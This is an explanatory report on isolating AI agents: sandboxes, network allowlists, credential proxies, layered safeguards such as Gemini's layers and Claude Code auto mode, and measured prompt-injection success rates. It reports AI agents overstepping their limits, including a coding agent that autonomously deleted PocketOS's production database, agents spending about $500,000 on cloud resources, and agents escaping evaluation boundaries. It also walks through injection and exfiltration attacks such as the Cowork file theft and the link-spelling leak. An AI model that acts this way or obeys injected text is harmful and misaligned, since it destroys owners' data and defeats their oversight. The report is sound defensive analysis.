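Anthropic reports that the established hypervisors and filters it uses have not failed, and that the failures occurred in components it built around them. This is one company's account of its own products, but it agrees with Marchand and colleagues' finding that models escaped most reliably through misconfiguration. It suggests that owners should worry more about how they set up a boundary than about which kind they choose.

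### Limits on the network

An agent with root in a perfect virtual machine can still attack strangers' computers or publish everything it holds if the machine has an open internet connection. The usual remedy is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else blocked. The list must be kept where the agent cannot edit it. In one common arrangement, the virtual machine has no network connection of its own, only a channel to a proxy, a program on the host that forwards requests. When a program in the virtual machine requests a page, the proxy forwards the request only if the site's name is on the list. The agent cannot use root inside the virtual machine to override the proxy, because the proxy runs outside it.

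A list of names is a coarse control, however. Docker warns that its default list contains broad patterns, such as every address ending in googleapis.com, which covers many services besides AI. Most web traffic is also encrypted, so a simple proxy can check only the destination name a program gives, and a program can sometimes disguise its real destination. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more, but the owner has to make the agent's programs accept the proxy's certificate.

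In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says many allowlists fail because they include the public sites where programmers download software packages and anyone can publish them. He would give the agent an internal store of approved packages instead, start with no network access, and add exact host names as the work requires them.

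### Credentials the agent never holds

Many tasks need a credential, such as the key to a company's code repository. An agent that can read the key can leak it. Two measures reduce this risk in different ways.

A short-lived token is a credential that soon expires, which limits how long a stolen copy is useful. Thakker warns owners to check what is stored next to it, because if the agent can also read a refresh token, which is used to get new tokens, a thief can keep renewing access.

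A credential proxy keeps the secret out of the agent's environment altogether:

1. The agent sends a request without the secret.
2. The proxy, outside the boundary, checks where the request is going.
3. If it permits the destination, it adds the secret and forwards the request.
4. The service's answer goes back to the agent.

Thakker's preferred design combines a proxy with short-lived credentials. The proxy obtains a credential for each call, and the agent cannot leak it because the agent never holds it.

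Neither measure stops an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. Suppose a proxy holds the key to the owner's online photo archive, and an attacker uses an email to persuade the agent to request the deletion of an album. The attacker doesn't need the key, because the proxy adds it to the agent's request, and the archive deletes the album. The proxy has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

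Programmers often log in to other computers with private keys held by a small helper program. In one documented example, Docker Sandboxes make the owner's helper available inside the microVM by default. The keys stay on the host, but any program in the microVM can use the helper to log in to other computers or sign data with them.

A proxy needs its own rules to avoid this. Thakker proposes giving each agent its own identity and, when the agent works for one person, attaching that person's identity to every request too. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. This prevents employees from using the agent to open files they could not open themselves. It does not protect the photo album, because the owner is allowed to delete albums. To protect the album, the proxy must distinguish between operations, for instance by forwarding requests to view photographs and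 refusing requests to delete them.

### A perfect virtual machine with a production key

An agent inside a virtual machine that nothing can escape can still delete a company's production database, the live one that customers use, if the machine contains the database's key. The agent only has to send an ordinary request to the service that hosts the database, which it can do while the virtual machine works as designed.

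PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in much this way in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used a token that was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions at Railway, the company's hosting provider. One request deleted the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, so a token that expired after ten minutes would not have prevented it.

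An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. It now applies the delay to those too.

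A better boundary around the agent's machine would have made no difference here, and a credential proxy would have helped only if it refused deletions. A token limited to the test environment, backups stored elsewhere, and a service that delays deletion would have been useful. Agents can also spend money through the same kind of access. Thakker mentions agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours.

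### A machine with no network whose code runs elsewhere

Suppose the agent works on a computer with no network connection and no secrets. It writes a program, which the owner copies to her laptop and runs. The program can then use her files, logins and network connection. If an attacker's text influenced the agent, perhaps through a document she had copied onto the isolated computer, the isolation only delayed the harm until she ran the attacker's code under her own account.

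The crossing is often less visible than this. Docker Sandboxes can share a project folder with the host, so the agent's changes appear immediately on the owner's laptop. Some files in such a folder run automatically when a programmer builds the project, saves a version of it or just opens it in an editor. Others don't appear in the usual list of changes. Claude Code had a related flaw. It read a project's settings, and could run commands from them, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer first.

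Docker advises owners to review an agent's files as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger, which takes more discipline than many people have. In Docker's essay, the writer let an agent rework a blog with 146 posts and checked that the site built correctly, looked right and loaded quickly. But he had not read every script the agent touched, and he had never opened one of the folders whose files can run automatically.

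In Docker's "clone mode", the agent edits a private copy of the owner's files, and no changes reach the original until the owner fetches them. She can review the changes first, but clone mode does not check them for her, and Rice's theorem rules out a checker that could do so reliably for every program. The agent can also still read the original folder, including any passwords saved there. The owner can run the finished program in another isolated environment. That works for a game or a calculation, but a program that prepares her tax return will eventually need her tax records.

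### An allowed website that carries data out

Claude Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's address, because the product cannot work without the model. The security company PromptArmor showed that this was enough to steal files, in an attack described by Willison (2026) on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the key to an account the attacker held with Anthropic. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the proxy let them through because the destination was permitted. The attack worked even on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

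Anthropic concluded that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now regards each entry as a grant of capability, because the entry permits everything that anyone can do at that address. For example, many allowlists include GitHub, and a proxy that checks only domain names cannot distinguish an agent reading documentation there from one publishing its owner's passwords.

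Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, which passes a request to Anthropic's address only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. If the agent had root there, it could tamper with the proxy.

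Even an agent that may only read web pages can send information, because its choice of pages can carry a message. Anthropic's chat product, Claude, was not allowed to visit web addresses that the model had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison reports that Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet and got the model to spell out its user's name by following them. With 26 links on each page, ten visits can convey any one of 26¹⁰ values, or about 141 trillion. Anthropic has since closed this route.

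Thakker doubts that network controls can solve the problem, because a request to an approved site can carry data in its web address. He would rather require a person's approval for anything an agent sends out after it has read untrusted text. Dongol's fence is a stricter form of the same idea.

### The claim that isolation supports

If the boundary around an isolated agent holds, the agent can affect nothing outside it except through the connections the owner has opened. The boundary does not protect the files and keys inside it. The blast radius therefore includes everything inside the boundary, everything the agent's credentials authorise, anything the sites it may contact will accept from it, and whatever people later take out and use. The blast radius is larger still if the boundary fails, as happened when agents in OpenAI's evaluations got around theirs.

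Owners can limit the damage an agent does to shared files without changing the isolation boundary. Cowork, for example, can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent write files but not delete them. The second setting would stop the agent from deleting family photographs, though it could presumably still overwrite them. A copy stored elsewhere protects against both deletion and overwriting.

Listing everything inside an agent's sandbox takes some care. In Docker Sandboxes, a shared folder may contain a hard link, a second name for a file stored somewhere else on the host, and the agent can then read and change that file. Several sandboxes can also share a store of skills, so one agent may alter instructions that another follows later. Deleting a virtual machine removes what was in it but leaves everything the agent wrote to shared places. Thakker warns that after an attack the owner has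 to clean everything the agent could write to, because one instruction left in its memory or in a shared file can restart the attack in the next session.

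## What several layers of defence add, and when they fail together

A boundary around an agent limits what the agent can reach, but everything the owner lets through remains exposed. Developers therefore add other safeguards, such as filters on incoming mail, rules about who may receive files, approval requests and backups. Defence in depth means arranging different safeguards so that one can fail without causing a loss. How much protection this adds depends on how good each safeguard is and, often even more, on whether they fail for the same reasons.

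### Where the idea comes from

"Defence in depth" began as a military term. An army prepares several positions, one behind another, so that an attacker who breaks through the first has lost time and strength before reaching the next.

Nuclear engineers worked the idea out in more detail. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives its history. Designers first placed several physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment, then realised that the barriers needed protection too. They came to distinguish five levels of defence. Good design and construction should keep the plant running normally. If it doesn't, control systems should detect and correct the problem. If that fails, special safety systems take over, and if those fail, staff try to stop a severe accident from getting worse. If radioactive material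 escapes anyway, emergency services protect the people nearby.

The later levels assume that the earlier ones have failed. A backup stored away from an agent's machine works the same way, since it lets the owner recover the family photographs after the agent deletes them. The IAEA also insists that having several levels does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. An owner who switches off the sandbox because approval prompts are on breaks this rule.

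The psychologist James Reason pictured layered defence as slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Each slice is a safeguard, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Several imperfect layers can therefore protect well, but the holes are not always scattered at random. One event can open a hole in every slice, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

In 1996, the IAEA warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. In 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's engineered systems held up remarkably well, even far beyond the conditions they were built for. But its designers had applied defence in depth only in a rudimentary way. This included checking that the plant could survive any single failure, but the tsunami caused many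 failures together.

### Copies and differences

A spare copy of a safeguard provides redundancy, which is not the same as defence in depth. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) distinguishes redundancy, which usually means identical copies, from diversity, which means deliberate differences. Identical copies work well against accidents that affect one copy at a time, but they do little against a design fault, because every copy has it.

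One of their examples is the set of 13 root name servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. A flood at one site leaves the other 12 working. If each server has its own well-chosen password, an attacker who wants to control them all has to break in 13 times. If all the servers run software with the same hidden flaw, breaking into the other 12 after the first takes almost no extra work. And if corrupting one server is enough to mislead the whole set, the extra servers only give the attacker more ways in.

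Designers can make safeguards differ by keeping them apart, for example on separate machines with separate power supplies, or by building them differently, so that two programs do the same job by different methods. Littlewood and Strigini expect most from what they call tailored diversity, in which designers make each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. This requires knowing what each layer misses, and few agent developers publish that.

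### Gemini's layers

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* follows Gemini through one task. A user asks why last month's electricity bill was $389 and tells Gemini to check the supplier's website and the old bills in the mailbox. The table lists the safeguards roughly in the order the task meets them. Persuasive text cannot change the decision of a deterministic layer, which applies fixed rules, but it may change the judgement of a model-based layer.

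| Layer | What it does in this task | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | Runs the browser and Gemini's code in a microVM in Google's cloud | Deterministic |
| Safety classifiers | Scan bills, emails and web pages for hidden instructions before the planning model reads them | Model-based |
| Checks in the model | Look for prompt injection as Gemini reads, and help it treat the text as information | Model-based |
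| Link rules | Restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send data to | Deterministic |
| Policy Guardian, fast path | Passes routine commands and file edits quickly | Deterministic |
| Policy Guardian, safety judge | Compares riskier commands with the user's request and the session so far | Model-based |
| Action Safety Agent | Checks actions on websites and connected services, such as a change of rate plan | Google doesn't specify, but probably model-based |
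| Confirmation and takeover | The user confirms high-impact actions and signs in to the supplier's website personally | A person |

A harmful action has to get past only the layers that cover it. Policy Guardian covers commands and files inside the microVM, while the Action Safety Agent covers websites and connected services. The Action Safety Agent therefore doesn't check a command that deletes the user's downloaded bills. An estimate of how well the layers work together against a particular attack has to count only the layers in that attack's path.

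The layers also depend on each other. Except on sign-in pages, the user mostly has a say only when Policy Guardian or the Action Safety Agent asks. If the Action Safety Agent mistakes a harmful change for a harmless one, the user is never asked, so one error defeats both layers.

Google writes that it built each layer assuming another could miss something. Its own security teams tested the whole system by planting hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages, then turned their findings into automated tests. Google gives no miss rate for any layer or for the whole system, so its account is evidence of careful design but doesn't show how many attacks get through.

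### OpenClaw's hardened baseline

OpenClaw's hardened configuration takes a different approach. Gemini keeps its shell and surrounds it with checks, but the "hardened baseline" that OpenClaw published in May 2026 removes the shell. Its main settings are these:

- The gateway accepts connections only from its own machine and requires a long random token.
- Each person who writes to the agent gets a separate conversation, and unknown senders on WhatsApp need the owner's approval.
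- In WhatsApp groups, the agent responds only when someone mentions it.
- The agent gets a set of tools meant for messaging. The configuration denies it the tools for running commands, handling files and automating tasks, and it cannot start other agent sessions or send messages to them.

An agent with these baseline settings can hold a conversation but cannot tidy a folder, install a program or run a script, so it lacks nearly everything that people mean by root access. OpenClaw advises owners to start with these settings and then turn tools back on for agents they trust.

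The baseline is still valuable because an attacker can't make the agent use tools it doesn't have. It also stops the agent from editing its own configuration file, at least until the owner turns an unrestricted shell back on.

Some layers appear in the settings file but give no protection, so an owner who counts safeguards from that file will count too many. OpenClaw includes an audit command that looks for such cases. One is a sandbox that the owner has configured but never switched on. Another is a list of forbidden commands for connected devices that has no effect because the software checks only the exact command name and ignores the text passed to the shell.

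### How miss rates multiply

Suppose an attack has to get past four layers, which miss 10%, 10%, 20% and 5% of attacks. These numbers are invented. If the layers miss attacks independently, the share that gets past all four is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Four mediocre layers have become one very good defence, which explains much of the appeal of layering.

Now suppose that 2% of attacks have something in common that defeats all four layers, and that the layers miss the remaining 98% independently at the rates above. The share that gets through is

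0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0201,

or about 2%, some 200 times as many. A fifth layer with a 10% miss rate would hardly help if it had the same weakness, because the 2% would still get through. Halving the common weakness would almost halve the total.

Only a test of the complete system would reveal the problem. Testing each layer separately would give miss rates of 11.8%, 11.8%, 21.6% and 6.9%, since each layer misses the 2% as well as its own share of the rest. Multiplying these rates gives a combined miss rate of about 1 in 4,800, but the true rate is nearly 100 times higher.

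Layers can also miss the same attacks without any single event that disables them all, simply because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for two detectors, A and B. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that A misses a particular attack x, and let Q_A be A's average miss rate over all the attacks that arrive. Define θ_B(x) and Q_B in the same way. Even if the two detectors miss each particular attack independently,

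P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, zero if their misses are unrelated, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

For example, suppose half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle, again with invented numbers. Filter A misses 2% of the crude ones and 38% of the subtle ones, which averages 20%. If filter B has the same miss rates, the product rule predicts that 4% of attacks get past both filters, but the true figure is 7.2%. If B's rates are reversed, so that it is good at subtle attacks and poor at crude ones, only 0.76% get past both. This is below the 4% predicted under independence, although B's average miss rate is 20% in both cases.

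An attacker can also choose to send only subtle attacks, in which case 14.4% get past the matching pair but only 0.76% get past the complementary pair. This is a strong reason to choose layers by which attacks they miss as well as by their average scores. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask for miss rates by type of attack and warn that the two top-ranked detectors may not form the best pair.

The cited evidence on independence comes mostly from ordinary software. Experiments found that when separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions' failures were quite strongly correlated. Engineers had hoped the failures would be independent, so that two failure rates of one in a thousand would combine to one in a million. The combined systems were still much more reliable, on average, than a single version. Diverse layers are therefore usually worth having, but multiplying their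 miss rates usually underestimates how often they will all miss the same attack.

### Causes that agent safeguards share

Layers can fail together when they rely on similar models. If the agent, the filter on its input and the judge of its actions all come from one company's family of models, they may have learned from much the same data and misread the same sentence in the same way. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past all four detectors they tested, which shows that using a separate model is not enough to make a layer safe. An attacker can write one text that both misleads the agent and gets past the model checking it.

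Designers can reduce this risk by giving the models different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two safeguards. One scans web pages, files and command output for hostile instructions before the agent reads them. The other is a classifier that replaces the human approver. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the outside text or the agent's explanations, so a hostile page cannot instruct it directly and the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic argues that getting past both safeguards is much harder than getting past either one. That is plausible, but the classifier and the agent are both Claude models, so they may share some weaknesses.

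Safeguards can also fail together because they run on the same machine. Root access lets the agent change all of them, and a flaw in the machine's kernel may defeat them all at once. Designers of nuclear plants use separate fire zones so that one fire doesn't disable every safeguard. Similarly, an agent's owner can rely on a control on another machine, such as a bank's confirmation prompt on the owner's phone.

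One person's settings can also undo several layers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users made these changes without being attacked, because they found the prompts tiresome. An administrator who feels the same way about all the safeguards can turn them off in an afternoon.

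Some layers only raise an alarm, so they all depend on someone responding. Gregoire's *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes this point about the fences and doors around reactors, which detect or delay intruders. An agent's logs and warnings have the same weakness, and there may be little time to respond, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds.

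A layer of defence can also miss an attack that takes effect later. In their review *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, which uses OpenClaw as its main case, Xu and Chen (2026) trace how one hostile instruction can enter through a web page, cause an action, be saved in the agent's memory and spread through its connections to other systems. They find that many defences protect only one of these stages. For example, a filter that scans new web pages may never check an instruction the agent saved last week.

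### People as a layer

The people who approve commands are often tired or busy, and most of the commands they see are harmless, so human approval may be a weaker extra layer than the difference between a person and a language model suggests. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. Most of these commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

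Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic approver, blocked 937 of the same commands.

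In this test, a person clicking through prompts would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. According to the published counts, auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If both had reviewed every command, 110 (10.4%) would still have got through. The product rule predicts 9.5%, so the two missed the same commands slightly more often than they would have if their misses were independent. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

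One reason for caution is that the testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Another is that the company that ran the test sells the automatic approver. Careful reviewers of important systems would probably do better. But low stakes can't easily explain the drop over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

People seem to pay more attention to approval requests that are rarer and more meaningful. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because of taste rather than because they noticed a danger, but the difference still favours asking about a whole plan or a payment over asking about every command. Google chose to interrupt the user only for high-impact actions, which fits this advice as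 long as the system recognises those actions.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, calls human oversight a core safeguard but warns that approval prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Such prompts can be worse than none if the owner removes a stronger limit because they are in place.

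### Automatic approval

Auto mode decides in two stages. A fast check looks at each action that the built-in rules have not already allowed and flags anything suspicious. A slower check then reconsiders only the flagged actions. Anthropic published these results for an earlier version:

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
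| Harmful actions missed, of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its task | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, of 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check made the system miss more harmful actions. The system blocks an action only if both checks object, so the second can reverse a correct block but cannot catch anything the first let through. In the earlier example with four layers, by contrast, any one layer could stop the attack. The order and authority of layers therefore matter as much as their number. Requiring both checks to object reduces false alarms, which matters for usefulness, but it is not defence in depth against harmful actions.

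Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, but that did not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The agent had presumably misread the request in much the same way, so its error and the classifier's appear to have a common cause.

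Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, which built artificial attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic notes that the attacks are harsher than ordinary use, so neither figure is an estimate of how often auto mode misses something in a normal session.

The most impressive test result for auto mode, no successes in 720 attempts at prompt injection, is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, the latest Claude models let through only 0.09% of attacks on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the system they were testing. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation.

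### When the approver blocked the clean-up

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how, during Rehberger's attack in August, the auto mode safeguard allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked the agent's attempts to stop it.

A command that stops a running program can reasonably look dangerous. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, auto mode blocked an attempt to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. An approver has to know what the agent has just discovered to distinguish such an attempt from a clean-up. In the design Anthropic had described earlier, the classifier receives neither command results nor the agent's reasoning. If that was still true in August, the restriction that protected the classifier from hostile text also excluded the evidence that the clean-up was justified.

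Willison added a correction three days later. Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed hostile instructions from the website. The agent ran what looked like ordinary code in a folder where an attacker's file had taken the place of a standard component. Layers that screen for hostile instructions are unlikely to catch this kind of attack, but a sandbox with restricted network access would still limit the damage.

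The case also shows that adding a layer can introduce a new way to fail. A safeguard that can block actions should have an exception for emergencies, ideally one outside the agent's control. For example, the owner or a program on the host could stop the whole virtual machine without asking the approver.

### Realistic model or false assurance?

Supporters of layered defence argue that there is no better option. Nobody has a security proof that covers a useful agent with a free-form shell, and a boundary doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless traffic on the channels it permits. The Frontier Model Forum recommends fixed limits outside the model and warns against relying on detection alone. But it doubts that fixed limits on their own can balance security with usefulness, so it suggests adding classifiers that make attacks succeed less often. On this view, an imperfect filter is worth having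 because the other layers don't have to stop the attacks it blocks.

Brauchler, who tests AI systems for the security company NCC Group, makes the opposing case in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. He argues that guardrails, the filters and checks meant to keep a model's behaviour within limits, are "not security boundaries" because they work statistically, and that attackers will get past every one of them. He thinks AI developers have acted much as web developers would have if they had met every new danger with a filter for suspicious requests and left the applications behind it unrepaired. As evidence, he presented cases in which AI applications had exposed administrators' passwords or allowed outsiders to run code in a company's internal cloud. These cases show that the failures are serious, but not how common they are.

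False assurance can also come from how people respond to a safeguard. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets the agent work longer without interruption. An owner who trusts it may give the agent more access and check on it less, which would offset some of the safety gained. Anthropic has evidence to the contrary. Among real sessions that its systems had flagged for review, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is inconclusive because users choose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and unflagged sessions are left out.

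Defenders of layers can reply that boundaries fail too. Hypervisors have flaws, owners misconfigure containers, and Ayush Paul found a gap in Claude's deterministic rule about which links it could open. If protection had to be free of such failures, nothing would qualify. The IAEA likewise accepts that no reactor design can guarantee against conditions worse than its designers planned for, and it treats this as a reason for further levels of defence.

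Brauchler argues that some controls still work after the model has been fooled, and that designers should build those first. Like the rule David C relayed, his approach would cut a model's privileges to match the least trusted text it has read, with a similar loss of usefulness.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Brauchler accepts guardrails as "defense-in-depth measures, not first-order security controls". Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic answered Rehberger's report in similar terms, describing auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and naming operating-system isolation together with network controls as the real boundary. The charge of false assurance therefore applies mainly to owners and vendors who treat a guardrail as a boundary, such as an owner who reads "89% of dangerous commands blocked"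 and moves the agent out of its sandbox.

Brauchler also proposes a useful test, which is to imagine that an attacker has replaced every model in the system and see what still prevents the loss. For Gemini, this removes the classifiers, the safety judge and probably the Action Safety Agent, along with any confirmation request that depends on them. The microVM and the link rules would remain. An OpenClaw agent on the hardened baseline could still send misleading messages and reveal what people had told it, but it could not run commands or open files. If its owner turned the shell back on outside a sandbox, hardly anything on that machine would still stop the attacker.

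## The risk that remains after hardening, and how it is measured

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Suppose an owner has moved her OpenClaw agent into a virtual machine, restricted its network connection, kept her passwords outside the machine and stored a backup elsewhere. The agent still reads her mail and can answer it, so a hostile email can still do some harm. To estimate this risk, she needs to know how often something is likely to go wrong and how much she would lose. She can work out the possible loss from the agent's blast radius. The frequency is harder to estimate, because testers have measured only some of the ways an agent can fail, and their results vary widely with the method.

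### Six causes of residual risk

Each safeguard works against some causes of failure and does nothing about others.

| Cause | What reduces it most | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt injection | A more resistant model, filters, fewer tools | Attacks that get past the model and use a tool the agent still has |
| Misuse of permitted access | Narrow credentials, approval of each exact payment or message | Harmful uses that look like ordinary ones |
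| Unknown flaws in the boundary | Prompt updates, a second boundary of a different kind | Flaws that attackers find before the developers do |
| Poisoned add-ons | Review before installation, a private store of approved packages | Harmful code or instructions that reviewers miss |
| Settings that drift | A configuration the agent cannot edit, regular audits | Exceptions that people have made since the last audit |
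| The agent's own unsanctioned acts | Limits on access, monitoring, backups | Harm within those limits, before anyone responds |

The causes can combine. A poisoned add-on may contain a prompt injection, and a forgotten exception increases the damage any other cause can do.

An agent can misuse the access it has been given even if every safeguard works as designed. For example, an agent allowed to pay invoices of up to €200 can pay a false one for €180. The owner can lower the limit or restrict payments to known payees, but some false invoices will still meet these rules.

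Unknown flaws are hard to estimate, and even known ones are hard to count. In *ASTELD*, a study that classifies agent platforms, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) cite more than 100 security advisories for OpenClaw by April 2026, whereas OpenCVE listed more than 400 entries. They attribute such differences to the trackers' counting rules. One tracker added nine entries in four days in March. For an owner, the total is a weaker measure of risk than how long her machine runs with a serious flaw that the developers have already fixed.

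Settings drift because people make an exception for one task and then forget it. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without an approval prompt. An update can also change a default that the owner relied on.

Testers have published success rates mainly for prompt injection and, more recently, for unsanctioned acts. For the other four causes, most of the evidence comes from incidents, which show that a failure can happen but rarely show how often it does.

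### Attack success rates for the newest models

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, or of targets successfully attacked, in a specified test. Developers publish these rates in system cards, their reports on how they tested a new model. Several cards use attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 Gray Swan attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The attacks aimed to steal or destroy data, take over systems or make unauthorised payments. With Astra's safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, averaged over the scenarios.

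Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a Gray Swan attack success rate for Opus 5 of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. These figures are a reasonable guide to Claude Opus 5.5, which performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The *System Card* also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

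Gray Swan also publishes its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* relay some of its results. All the figures in this table refer to Gray Swan attacks:

| Model | Who published the figure | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
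| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | 94.3% |

The two system cards give different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their tests must have differed in some way, perhaps in the selection of attacks. The 2.0% and 8.5% rates therefore don't reliably show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. Comparisons between figures from the same publisher are more reliable.

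In Gray Swan's own comparison, attacks succeeded about 40 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant. OpenClaw owners can choose among models from many companies, so this choice alone can greatly change the risk of prompt injection. Open models, which people can download and run themselves, generally did worse than closed ones. An owner who runs an open model at home to keep her data away from a provider may therefore make that data easier for attackers to reach.

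Cheaper models can also be less resistant to attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it did worse than Opus 5.5, mostly when operating a computer through its graphical interface.

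OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. Astra withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. At the remaining success rate of 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% in the Gray Swan test. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI had used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the model had already faced similar attacks. The outside test is probably a better guide to attacks that OpenAI did not anticipate.

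### Why one model has several attack rates

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has at least five published rates for prompt injection:

| Rate | What the testers counted |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Contest attacks that caused a harmful action and also hid it from the user |
| 1.4% | Individual attacks on a browser agent with improved safeguards |
| 4.7% | Individual attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark |
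| 8.0% | Individual attacks on the browser agent with no added safeguards |
| 63.0% | Gray Swan targets that fell to at least one of 100 attempts |

None of these figures contradicts the others. A vendor could quote the first and a critic the last, and both would be correct.

In its browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported the share of all attacks that worked. That rate doesn't show how many environments were compromised. In a hypothetical test with ten environments and 1,000 attempts, 14 successes would give a rate of 1.4% whether they all occurred in one environment or were spread over all ten. The difference matters to an owner because a single success may be enough to lose her files.

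How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

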